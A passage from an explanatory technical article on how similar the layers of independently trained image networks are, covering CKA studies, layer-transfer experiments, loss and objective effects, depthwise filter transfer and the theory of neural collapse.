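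In comparisons of shallower and deeper networks, the extra layers appeared to fall between the existing ones, so layers at similar relative depths still corresponded. But in a network with each layer repeated eight times, more than half the layers closely resembled the last one, and the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer's activations stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

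Kornblith and colleagues found that when networks trained from different seeds have similar layers, what those layers share is mainly the directions along which activations vary most. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, which is the number of categories in CIFAR-10.

### Categories agree more than individual images

Neuroscientists often use a single trained network as a model of the brain. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) asked how much comparisons between networks and brains depend on the network's random seed. They trained ten copies of each of two convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. The copies saw the same images in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. In the nine-layer architecture, All-CNN-C, accuracy ranged only from 84.4% to 85.9%.

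The team passed 1,000 test images through each network and recorded the 499,500 pairwise distances between images in each layer. They computed the squared correlation between two networks' lists of distances. This score was high in the first layer and fell by the last layer to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in the seven-layer architecture. Training networks on entirely separate images of the same categories produced a similar drop, so in this experiment the seed mattered about as much as the choice of training images.

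Most of the difference between networks was within categories. The team averaged the activations for the 100 images of each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages. This raised the score in the last layer of All-CNN-C from 44% to 88%. Averaging alone does not explain the increase, because averages over random groups of images gave significantly lower scores. Two networks may both place cats nearer to dogs than to lorries but differ in which cat photographs they place close together. A classification loss rewards separating cats from lorries but does little to favour one arrangement of the cats over another.

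The size of the decline depends partly on the measure and the training method. Replacing correlation distance with straight-line distance raised the last-layer score from 44% to 74%. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised it from 44% to about 65% when the switch-off probability was 0.6.

Similarity can fall and then partly recover in deeper layers. In ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the score was lowest, at 62%, in the first layer after the convolutions, then rose to 84% in the next layer. Li and colleagues had also found a partial recovery, in the fifth convolutional layer. The labels constrain a classifier's final layers more directly than its middle layers, which may make networks trained from different seeds more similar again near the output.

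### Very wide and very deep networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that large networks don't always converge at every depth, although Kornblith and colleagues' result on width might suggest that they would. They trained ResNets of up to 164 layers on CIFAR-10, and others with up to ten times the usual number of channels. Within the largest networks, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, a pattern they called the block structure. It appeared mostly in the last two of the network's three stages.

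Every seed of a large network had a block, although its size and position varied. The block's contents were specific to each network. Layers inside the block had very low CKA with those of another seed, while layers outside it showed some similarity. Among networks without a block, layers matched at about the same relative depth, even when the networks differed in width and depth.

The block depends on the size of the network relative to its training set. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architecture on fewer images, narrower networks developed a block too. Removing the skip connections, which add a group of layers' input to its output, did not prevent the block from forming.

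The low CKA between blocks needs careful interpretation. Inside a block, a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for most of the variation in the activations. CKA can be written in terms of principal components as

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²),

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the two layers' principal components, each a unit-length list of values across the inputs, and λᵢ and μⱼ are proportional to the variance along them. Suppose each layer has two components with weights 9 and 1. Let the large components be unrelated to anything in the other layer and the small ones be identical. The only non-zero term in the numerator is 1 × 1 × 1, and the denominator is 9² + 1² = 82, so CKA is about 0.01. Without the large components it would be 1. (These numbers are invented.) A low score between two blocks therefore shows that their dominant directions differ, but it leaves open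 how much else they share.

Much of the block also seems redundant. Simple classifiers trained on layers inside it improved little from one layer to the next, and deleting some of those layers barely affected the network's accuracy.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that wider networks agree more. Width may increase agreement only until a network becomes very large for its dataset, though the two studies also used different architectures.

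### Convolutional networks and transformers

Relative depth is a less reliable guide to which layers are similar when the architectures differ more. A convolutional filter combines only nearby positions, so a convolutional network needs many layers to relate distant parts of an image. A vision transformer uses self-attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of vectors from patches anywhere in the image.

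Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to compare ResNets with vision transformers. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's layers, and the upper half resembled the next third, so the end of the ResNet corresponded to a point about 58% of the way through the transformer. Comparing layers only at equal relative depths would therefore understate how similar the two networks are.

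The final third of the transformer was less similar to every part of the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues think this is because those layers mainly update the class token, an extra vector that gathers information for the final classification. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* summarises the same study as finding that early layers diverge and later ones converge, which does not fit this result.

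Early access to distant patches explains part of the mismatch. Each self-attention layer has several heads, each of which mixes information from the patches separately. In the transformer's first block, the heads that attended mostly to nearby patches produced features most similar to those of the early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the average attention distance increased. Large transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without first training on a much larger image collection, did not learn this local attention in their lowest layers and performed much worse.

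Skip connections carry early information forward and keep a transformer's layers similar to one another. Transformers trained without skip connections in one block showed very little similarity between the layers before that block and the layers after it.

### The depth profile on ImageNet

Most of these studies rely on one measure each, and some use only small images. Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of convolutional classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19) that differed only in random seed. They used linear regression, Procrustes and permutation to fit one network's activations to the other's. Each score is the correlation between the fitted activations and the other network's activations, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation.

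On ImageNet, all three measures were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. Kapoor and colleagues describe the deeper layers as still above 0.5. That cannot be true of the permutation score in every layer, as its lowest values show:

| Network | Lowest layer | Highest layer | Lowest after rotation | Highest after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
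| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The last two columns give the scores after a random rotation of one network's neurons. The rotation lowers the scores in all four networks, as it did in ResNet-18, but in the worst-matched layers the neurons correspond only loosely even before rotation.

The decline also appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-100. Replacing ordinary correlation with rank correlation, which reduces the influence of extreme values, had almost no effect, as did taking activations from a random position in the image instead of the centre. Layers at similar relative depths still matched best across different architectures, under both Procrustes and soft matching.

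Similarity also started high and fell with depth when Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks without labels, using a contrastive method called Momentum Contrast (MoCo). They also found a decline between pairs of vision transformers, for which they compared only the class token. Brain scans of four people who saw the same 1,000 photographs showed a similar pattern, matching best in early visual areas and less well in later ones.

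Kapoor and colleagues suggest that ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero, may explain why rotation lowers the permutation score in convolutional networks but not in transformers. ReLU can output a rotated copy of a layer only if the rotation keeps every activation non-negative. A rotation matrix with no negative entries can only reorder the neurons, because two non-negative rows are at right angles only if every column has a zero in at least one of them. This argument is incomplete because a matrix with some negative entries could still keep all the activations that actually occur non-negative, if those activations fill only part of the available space.

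### How much of the similarity comes from training

In Kapoor and colleagues' networks, training raised the mean Procrustes score about 145% above the untrained baseline in the shallower half and about 494% above it in the deeper half.

The deeper half has the larger percentage partly because it starts from a lower baseline. Suppose, using invented values, that the trained scores were 0.90 in the shallower half and 0.60 in the deeper half. The untrained scores would then be 0.90 / 2.45 ≈ 0.37 and 0.60 / 5.94 ≈ 0.10, so training would have added 0.53 in the shallower half and 0.50 in the deeper half. Little of the deeper half's similarity exists before training, but we can't conclude from the percentages that training adds more similarity there in absolute terms.

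The averages for the shallower half also obscure a difference in the first convolutional layers, where training changed the similarity between networks little and sometimes reduced it slightly. These layers are nearly linear from the start, so their representations are already very similar across networks before training. A high similarity score in the first layer is therefore weaker evidence of shared learning than the edge detectors that form there.

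### Most of the similarity appears in the first epoch

Kapoor and colleagues measured Procrustes similarity after each of the first ten epochs, or passes through the training images. Most of the increase in similarity had happened by the end of the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The same was true of the MoCo networks.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude from this result that shared image statistics, the architecture and the early dynamics of training account for most of the convergence. A common alternative explanation is the contravariance principle, which holds that a difficult task has few good solutions, so networks that learn to perform it well must end up alike. If that were the main cause, similarity should keep rising as the networks approach a good solution.

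The team considered whether two networks might look alike after one epoch because they are passing through the same temporary stage on the way to a common solution. To test this, they compared networks from each stage of training with fully trained ones. Similarity again rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off, so much of the geometry present after one epoch lasts until the end of training.

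The finding is stronger evidence that the final solution doesn't matter than that the task doesn't matter. One epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.28 million labelled images, and the labels affect the weights from the first update, so the networks can learn a good deal about the categories in that time. The MoCo result shows that early convergence doesn't require labels, but contrastive learning is also a task. One could separate the effect of the images from that of the task by training networks on the same photographs with randomly shuffled labels and checking whether the same similarity appears.

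Kapoor and colleagues also did not measure when in the first epoch the increase occurs, and they warn that their measures may miss later changes that are small but important for the task. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, Mehrer and colleagues found that their distance-based score was high after the first epoch and then fell, settling after about 50 of the 350 epochs. The seeds' representations therefore became less similar while the networks became more accurate. The score and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 across epochs, which Mehrer and colleagues take to mean that training on the task increases individual differences. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, since any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will be strongly correlated. But the fall in the score does show that representations may still be changing when another measure has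 plateaued.

### Unfamiliar images

Similarity also depends on the images used to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet-trained networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures, pictures with added noise and pictures with one object's texture on another's shape. The early layers were about as similar between seeds as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the deep layers became less similar. The MoCo networks showed the same pattern.

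In the deep layers, networks trained from different seeds were more similar to each other on image sets that they classified more accurately. This relationship was minimal in the early layers and grew stronger with depth.

Sketches and noisy pictures contain edges and contrasts, as photographs do, so detectors for these features can respond consistently to all three. Deep layers depend instead on combinations of features that were useful for the training images. Two networks can combine features similarly for ordinary photographs of dogs but differently for a silhouette of a dog. High similarity between deep layers on familiar photographs therefore does not show that two networks have learned the same general concept of a dog.

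## At what depth do features become specific to the task?

Two classifiers that differ only in random seed may develop similar deep layers because both are trained to separate the same categories. Training the networks on different tasks removes this explanation. If their early layers still match but their deep layers do not, the depth at which they diverge measures how far general-purpose features extend.

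*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) is the classic attempt to find this depth. Its premise is that features must change from general to specific somewhere between the first layer and the last. Edge and colour detectors appear in the first layer so regularly that researchers suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug when they are missing. The last layer of a classifier has one output per category, so it must be specific to the task.

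### Moving layers from one network to another

The experiment had four steps:

1. Divide ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 categories and about 645,000 images.
2. Train one eight-layer network, similar to AlexNet, on A and another on B.
3. Copy the first n layers of network A into a new network and freeze them, so that training cannot change them. Start the remaining layers from random weights and train them on B.
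4. Compare the new network's accuracy on B with that of the network trained on B from the start.

Yosinski and colleagues did this for every n from 1 to 7, in both directions and with four random splits. They count features as general to the extent that those features work for the other task, so generality depends on which two tasks are compared.

Lower accuracy in step 4 could mean that the copied features are specialised for A. But it could also come from cutting the network in two. Neighbouring layers learn together, and the upper ones may rely on the lower ones in ways that they cannot rediscover when the lower ones are frozen. The team called this fragile co-adaptation. To measure it, they copied the first n layers of network B, froze them and retrained the rest on B again. These features suit the task by construction, so any loss must come from the cut. This gives

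loss from co-adaptation = accuracy of B − accuracy with B's own layers frozen,
loss from specialisation = accuracy with B's layers frozen − accuracy with A's layers frozen.

As an invented example, suppose the three accuracies were 62%, 59% and 57%. Co-adaptation would account for three of the five percentage points lost, and specialisation for the other two.

The actual networks trained on B classified 62.5% of the validation images correctly, and the two causes dominated at different depths:

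| Layers copied | With B's own layers frozen | With A's layers frozen | Main cause of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss | None |
| 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss | Co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | Nearly recovered | Clear loss | Specialisation |

With seven layers copied from A, accuracy was about 8 percentage points below the original. Most of that gap must come from specialisation, because networks built on B's own seven layers almost matched the original. Without that control, the loss at layers 4 and 5 would have looked like specialisation too.

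A random split produces two similar tasks. For instance, ImageNet has 13 categories from the cat family, and each half receives six or seven of them. The team therefore made a second split that separated 551 categories of man-made things from 449 categories of natural things. The loss in accuracy at layer 7 rose to 25 points. They report no self-copied networks for this split, so this loss cannot be divided between the two causes in the same way.

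Even so, features from the distant task were far more useful than random ones. Networks with three or more layers of frozen random filters performed near chance. At least one of these networks had failed to train properly, though, so the random baseline may be too low.

Fine-tuning the copied layers instead of freezing them removed the loss. Networks that started from A's layers outperformed those trained only on B by 1.6 points on average. Networks that started from B's layers and trained for just as long did not show this gain, so the extra training time does not explain it.

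Like model stitching, this experiment tests whether one network's layers are useful to another. To find out whether the two networks learned the same thing, researchers have to compare their representations directly.

### Changing only the classification loss

The mildest way to change a network's objective is to keep the images and categories but change the loss, the formula that measures how wrong its answers are. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 16 blocks of layers, on ImageNet with nine different losses. One was softmax cross-entropy, the standard choice, which is lower when the network scores the right category higher relative to the others. Another penalised the squared difference between the network's scores and fixed targets.

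One paper used CKA to compare 18 networks, two for each loss function, trained from different random seeds. Most layers were highly similar whatever the loss. Consistent differences began around block 13, which the paper describes as the last third of the network, though by block count it is closer to the last fifth. In these late layers, pairs of softmax networks were still more similar than pairs trained with different losses, so the random seed alone does not explain the differences.

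The proportion of active neurons showed the same pattern. It was similar across losses in the first three of the network's four stages, but in the layer before the output, 92.8% of activations were non-zero with softmax, compared with under 25% for three of the other losses.

The late layers also differed in how tightly they grouped each category. The team measured this by

R² = 1 − (average distance within a category) / (average distance overall),

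where distance depends on the angle between two activation vectors. R² is 0 if images of one category are as spread out as images in general, and 1 if they all point in the same direction. To test how useful the features were for something else, the team froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last layer before the output. One of the eight new tasks was to recognise models of car:

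| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Accuracy on cars, features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% |

Networks with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet could therefore differ fourfold in accuracy on cars. Across all nine losses, those that separated the classes more tended to give lower average accuracy on the new tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A layer that packs all sports cars closely together discards the details needed to tell one sports car from another. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on cars instead, the accuracies ranged only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They attribute this narrow range to fine-tuning mainly changing the late layers, which is where the choice of loss had made the networks differ.

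All nine losses used the same labels, however, so agreement in the earlier layers might still depend on having those categories to learn.

### Removing the labels

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet-50 trained as a classifier with a ResNet-50 trained by SimCLR. SimCLR is a contrastive method that uses no labels and trains the network to match altered copies of the same picture. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10, with three seeds each.

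A ResNet's skip connections make its activations a running total of what each block adds. Grigg and colleagues compared two networks' running totals and additions separately. The running totals were highly similar at corresponding depths until the last of the four stages, which contains the final three blocks, and then diverged quickly. The additions were similar only in the very early layers, perhaps because both methods learn edge detectors there. Between those early layers and the last stage, the networks reached similar totals by adding different things.

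This makes the depth at which they diverge ambiguous, even for a single pair of networks. It would be near the end if we compare their accumulated representations, and near the beginning if we compare what each block contributes.

In the final stage, the supervised network's representation moved sharply towards the category labels, while SimCLR's became much less sensitive to alterations of the picture. SimCLR still retained information about the categories, since a linear classifier could read them more and more accurately from successive layers of both networks, up to the last block. Grigg and colleagues conclude that learning to ignore SimCLR's alterations also produces information about the categories, but that learning the categories does not make a network ignore the alterations.

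Besides having a different objective, SimCLR's networks trained for 1,300 epochs on strongly altered pictures, while the classifiers trained for 300 epochs on mildly altered ones. Some of the divergence in the late layers could come from the pictures rather than the objective.

### Where an object is, rather than what it is

*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), avoids that problem by keeping the images and architecture fixed. The team used a 3D graphics engine to generate up to 100 million pictures, each showing one object in a random position and pose against a random background. The engine recorded each object's position, distance, rotation and identity. The team then trained separate ResNets to estimate different items in this record. One network output only the distance, a single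 number, while another chose among 117 categories.

The networks were very similar through the early and middle layers and began to diverge in the fourth stage, as measured by CKA on 2,000 new pictures. In the earlier layers, networks with different targets were often at least as similar as networks with the same target and different seeds. The networks trained to estimate rotation diverged most from the rest.

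A network trained to report only distance can resemble one trained to name objects. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because it has to deal with everything else that varies in the pictures. A small image of a lorry and a large image of an apple may correspond to very different distances, so apparent size is a poor guide unless the network also represents something about the kind of object. To test the idea, they controlled how much the properties outside the target varied in the training pictures, and found that networks trained with more variation represented those properties better. They present this as a partial explanation. It suggests that the variety of the images can account for some of what networks learn that is usually credited to the task.

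The three comparisons all suggest a change about four-fifths of the way through the network. But they all relied on CKA and mainly on ResNet-50, whose final stage begins after block 13, where the number of channels doubles. We can't tell from them whether the change depends on relative depth or on that boundary.

### Does the objective matter for every set of images?

How similar late layers look can also depend on which images researchers use to compare them. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, examined 64 vision models on 23 datasets, from everyday photographs to medical scans. They took only one late layer from each model, so their results don't show how similarity changes with depth.

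They computed the CKA of every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated the scores from one dataset with the scores from another. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on photographs of animals and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on satellite images. The correlation is 1 because every score fell by the same amount, leaving the differences between pairs unchanged. The method therefore measures how consistent the pairs' relative similarity is across datasets rather than how similar the models are.

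The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets. Self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, even when compared with models of other kinds. Consistency was lowest between supervised classifiers and image–text models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Architecture mattered little, and model size mattered less than the training objective. Image–text models resembled one another most, although their similarities were not the most consistent.

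Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie features to particular categories, so the features work poorly for images outside those categories. This fits the car-recognition result above. Another explanation they offer is depth, because the layer researchers usually take from a self-supervised model may be further from its training task than the layer they take from a classifier. SimCLR, for example, adds a small network called a head on top of the ResNet during training, and researchers normally discard the head afterwards. Grigg and colleagues found much of the insensitivity to altered pictures in that head. If the depth explanation is right, self-supervised models may seem more general partly because the comparison leaves out their most specialised layers.

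The team also could not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data, because only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a supervised classifier. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* cites separate work from 2023 that also suggests the objective matters, since models with the same self-supervised objective tended to be more similar even across architectures.

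### The case that deep filters stay general

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, dispute that filters specialise with depth. Their evidence comes mainly from networks that use depthwise-separable convolution, which does the work of an ordinary convolution in two steps.

The activations in a convolutional layer form a stack of grids called channels, each recording where in the image one feature occurs. An ordinary filter looks for a spatial pattern across all the input channels at once. In a depthwise-separable layer, a depthwise step first applies one small filter Kᶜ to each channel Xᶜ separately, giving Yᶜ = Xᶜ ∗ Kᶜ, where ∗ means sliding the filter across the grid. A pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position:

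Z = Σᶜ wᶜYᶜ,

with a different set of weights w for each output channel. The depthwise filters handle the spatial patterns, and the pointwise weights decide which channels to combine.

The team repeated the man-made and natural split with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network of this type. They copied only the depthwise filters from the network trained on man-made things, froze them and trained everything else on natural things. Accuracy did not fall, however many layers they copied:

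| Depthwise filters | Accuracy on natural things |
|---|---|
| Learned on natural things | 86.9% |
| All copied from the man-made network | 86.9% |
| Copied, then shuffled between layers | 86.2% |
| Only those of the first three layers, repeated throughout | 86.9% |

The last row is the most striking. Filters from the start of the network did just as well in its deepest layers.

Further tests with a smaller ConvNeXt and six other datasets gave similar results. A network trained from scratch on about 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs identified the breed correctly 36.3% of the time. Retraining it with its own depthwise filters frozen raised this to 52.4%, and using filters learned from photographs of food added another 9.5 points. Filters from larger datasets generally did better, whether or not the subject matter was related. Filters also transferred from HorNet, a network with a substantially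 different design. Babaiee and colleagues propose that depthwise filters tend towards a common set regardless of dataset, task or architecture. This agrees with *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, where replacing ConvNeXt's learned filters with a few idealised shapes caused little loss.

### General filters and specialised mixing

This experiment and the 2014 one froze different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Yosinski and colleagues froze whole layers, including the weights that combine channels. Freezing only the depthwise filters leaves most of a layer free to adapt. With 768 channels in and out and 7 × 7 filters, the depthwise step has 49 × 768 = 37,632 weights and the pointwise step has 768² = 589,824, so the frozen part is about 6% of the total.

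General filters can also produce specialised features. For example, three depthwise filters might respond to activity slightly to the left, slightly to the right and slightly below. A network could apply the first two to channels that detect eyes and the third to a channel that detects noses, then add the outputs to get a crude face detector. If it applied the same filters to channels for headlights and number plates, it would get a detector for the front of a car. Only the choice of channels makes one feature specific to animals and the other to vehicles.

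If this is right, specialisation should show up in the pointwise weights. Babaiee and colleagues tested this by freezing the pointwise weights and retraining the depthwise filters. Even when they reused weights on the dataset that had produced them, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6% on food and from 96.9% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10. They describe the decrease as consistent, although their reported accuracy on the cat and dog breeds rose from 36.3% to 43.6%. As in 2014, losses on the original dataset are a sign of broken co-adaptation, so the team do not claim that the pointwise weights are specialised. The idea that specialisation lies in channel mixing reconciles the findings, but these experiments have not confirmed it.

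Their tests on ordinary convolutional networks challenge this idea more directly. A ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its original accuracy on natural things when all 49 of its convolutional layers came from the network trained on man-made things. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, about as much as the 2014 network. The team argue that if specialisation were inherent in convolutional networks, the deeper and more accurate ones should show more of it. But width could also explain the result. ResNet-50's final convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, compared with 512 in the two smaller networks, so it may retain more information that a new classifier can use.

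A reversed version of the experiment froze ResNet-18 from the output end and retrained the earlier layers. By the 2014 reasoning, the result would imply that late layers are general and early ones specific. A more cautious reading is that trainable layers can partly compensate for frozen ones on either side. The accuracy lost after a transfer would then depend on both how general the frozen features are and how much of the network can still adapt.

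### Where the change falls

| Study | What differed between the networks | Where specialisation appears |
|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues | Categories | Dominant at layers 6 and 7 of 8 (relative depth 0.75 to 0.88) |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Classification loss | From about block 13 of 16 (0.81) |
| Grigg and colleagues | Labels or contrastive learning | Last 3 of 16 blocks for running totals; soon after the earliest layers for additions |
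| Xie and colleagues | Property to estimate | Fourth of four stages (after 0.81 in ResNet-50) |
| Babaiee and colleagues | Categories or datasets | At no depth for depthwise filters |

The depth at which features become specific to the task depends partly on how different the tasks are. At the same layer, transferring features between man-made and natural classes in ImageNet lost three times as much accuracy as transferring them between randomly split classes. Networks that estimate rotation diverged more from the others than networks that estimate distance did. The depth also depends on whether a study tests filters, whole layers or what each block adds, and on whether it measures how similar features are or how useful they are.

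Relative depth depends partly on which layers are counted. The usual count leaves out the three layers of SimCLR's head. Adding them to the 16 blocks would move the start of the divergence that Grigg and colleagues found from 13/16 (0.81) to 13/19 (0.68), without any change to the network.

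## Why do the last layers of classifiers agree, and what does that show?

A classifier computes its category scores from its last hidden layer in one linear step. With long enough training, the labels can determine almost the whole arrangement of that layer's vectors, a state researchers call neural collapse. If two networks reach this state with the same labels, their last layers agree almost perfectly on the training images, but that agreement is evidence about the labels and the loss rather than about what the images contain.

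### The four parts of neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what they call the terminal phase of training, the period after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The cross-entropy loss can still fall during this phase as the gap between the right class's score and the other classes' scores widens.

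Let h be the last hidden layer's vector for an image, μₖ the average of h over the training images of class k, μ the average of all the class means, and K the number of classes. During the terminal phase, four things happen together:

- **NC1, variability collapse.** The vectors of all training images in class k shrink towards the single point μₖ.
- **NC2, simplex arrangement.** The centred means μₖ − μ approach equal lengths and equal angles, and spread as far apart as those conditions allow.
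- **NC3, self-duality.** The weights that compute the score of class k become proportional to μₖ − μ.
- **NC4, nearest centre.** The network chooses whichever class has its mean nearest to h.

The full name of the arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame. The cosine of the angle between any two centred means in it is

cos(μⱼ − μ, μₖ − μ) = −1/(K − 1).

This value follows from the centring. When the K centred means are rescaled to unit length, they sum to zero. If each pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1). The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so no set of K unit vectors can have a lower average cosine, which means none is more widely separated on average.

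With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. The means form an equilateral triangle, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with every side about 1.73 long. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the cosine is −1/999, or about −0.001, and the angle is 90.06 degrees, so the means are almost at right angles to one another. They need 999 dimensions to fit.

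If the classes are cats, dogs and lorries, cats are exactly as far from dogs as from lorries in the triangle. A perfect simplex therefore contains no information about which classes are similar.

### How often collapse occurs

Papyan and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They tried 10 learning rates per network on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, which produced 480 models. They then analysed the most accurate model for each pairing of network and dataset. Each dataset had the same number of images in every class.

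During training, the lengths of the class means became more equal, the cosines between them approached −1/(K − 1), and the variation within classes shrank relative to the variation between them. The networks' decisions on test images also came to match the nearest-centre rule. These changes continued well after the networks had stopped making training errors.

Papyan and colleagues argue that collapse improves generalisation. Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 pairings, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet it fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet.

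The training conditions favoured collapse. The team did not use the random image alterations common in training recipes, and they used only 600 images per class from ImageNet, which makes it easier to fit every training image. Classifiers trained on larger or constantly varying data may end up further from the simplex.

### Why the loss favours a simplex

The standard explanation uses a simplification called the unconstrained features model, which assumes that the earlier layers can produce any vector for any training image. The model therefore treats the last-layer vectors as free variables that the optimiser adjusts directly, along with the final weights, so the images no longer appear in the optimisation problem.

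Let wₖ be the weights that compute the score of class k. For a training image of class k with vector h, cross-entropy is

loss = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mₖⱼ)), where mₖⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ) · h

and the sum runs over the other classes. The margin mₖⱼ is the amount by which the right class outscores class j. Lengthening all the vectors would increase every margin, so the problem needs some limit on their total size. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, plays this role in ordinary training. With balanced classes, the best arrangement follows in three steps:

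1. **One vector per class.** For fixed weights, the loss is a convex function of h. Replacing the vectors of one class with their average therefore can't raise the average loss, and it reduces their total squared length unless they were already identical. This gives NC1.
2. **Weights that match the means.** Write hₖ for the shared vector of class k, w̄ for the average of the weight vectors, and W and H for the tables of all the wₖ and hₖ. The average margin over all pairs of classes is Σₖ (wₖ − w̄) · hₖ / (K − 1), which is at most ‖W‖‖H‖ / (K − 1). It reaches this limit only if w̄ is zero and each hₖ is proportional to wₖ, by the same positive factor. This gives NC3.
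3. **Equal margins.** The loss is also convex in the margins, so for a given average margin it is lowest when all of them are equal. Since hₖ is proportional to wₖ, equal margins mean that ‖hₖ‖² − hⱼ · hₖ is the same for every pair. Swapping j and k shows that all the lengths are equal, so all the angles are too. The vectors sum to zero, so they form a simplex, as in NC2. With equal lengths, the class with the highest score is also the one with the nearest mean, which gives NC4.

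For example, suppose three classes have vectors and weights of length 1, with each wₖ equal to hₖ. In the simplex, every margin is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the loss is log(1 + 2e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.369. If we move two of the classes to 90 degrees apart and put the third at 135 degrees from both, the average loss rises to 0.395. The third class's loss falls, but the losses of the two classes that moved closer together rise by more.

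In *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021) prove a related bound on the smallest margin in the whole dataset, which only a collapsed arrangement can reach. They also show that an explicit limit on the size of the vectors isn't necessary. Without one, the vectors grow forever under gradient descent with very small steps, but their directions move towards solutions with large margins once every training example is on the right side of the decision boundary.

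Training may not find the best arrangement even if one exists. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) prove that with cross-entropy and weight decay, the model has no local minima worse than the best solution. Wherever the gradient is zero, either the solution is already a simplex or some direction leads further downhill. They also fixed the final weights of a ResNet-18 to a simplex from the start and shrank its last hidden layer to one neuron per class, which cut memory use by over 20% without reducing accuracy.

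### Proofs for networks that see the data

The simplified model that makes these proofs possible defines vectors only for the training images, so it cannot generalise to new ones, as *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) acknowledges. The proofs also do not show whether a real network, which must compute its vectors from pixels, can reach the same solution.

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník et al., 2024) gives the first proof of NC1 for deep networks trained end to end by gradient descent. The proof applies to networks that are trained on squared error with weight decay, end in at least two linear layers, and have at least as many neurons in the first layer as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10).

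The proof starts from the fact that a network that fits its training data gives nearly identical outputs to all images in a class. Any variation within a class that remains in the last hidden layer must therefore lie in directions that the final weights ignore. Weight decay pushes consecutive linear layers into balance, so the layer below puts almost nothing into those directions, and little of this variation can remain. To prove NC2 and NC3 as well, Jacot and colleagues also assume that the solution either is close to the best possible one or fits the data almost exactly and remains stable at large learning rates. The class means then approach right angles to one another as the number of linear layers grows. Subtracting the average from equally long vectors at right angles produces a simplex, so this agrees with the earlier result.

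In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove NC1 without relying on balanced layers. They show that in a three-layer network with an infinitely wide first layer, variation within classes nearly vanishes wherever the loss and its gradient are both small. They also cite a result that when the unconstrained model has many layers and more than two classes, its best solutions satisfy NC1 but not NC2 or NC3. The theoretical case that each class shrinks to a point is therefore stronger than the case that the points form a simplex.

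### What agreement between collapsed networks means

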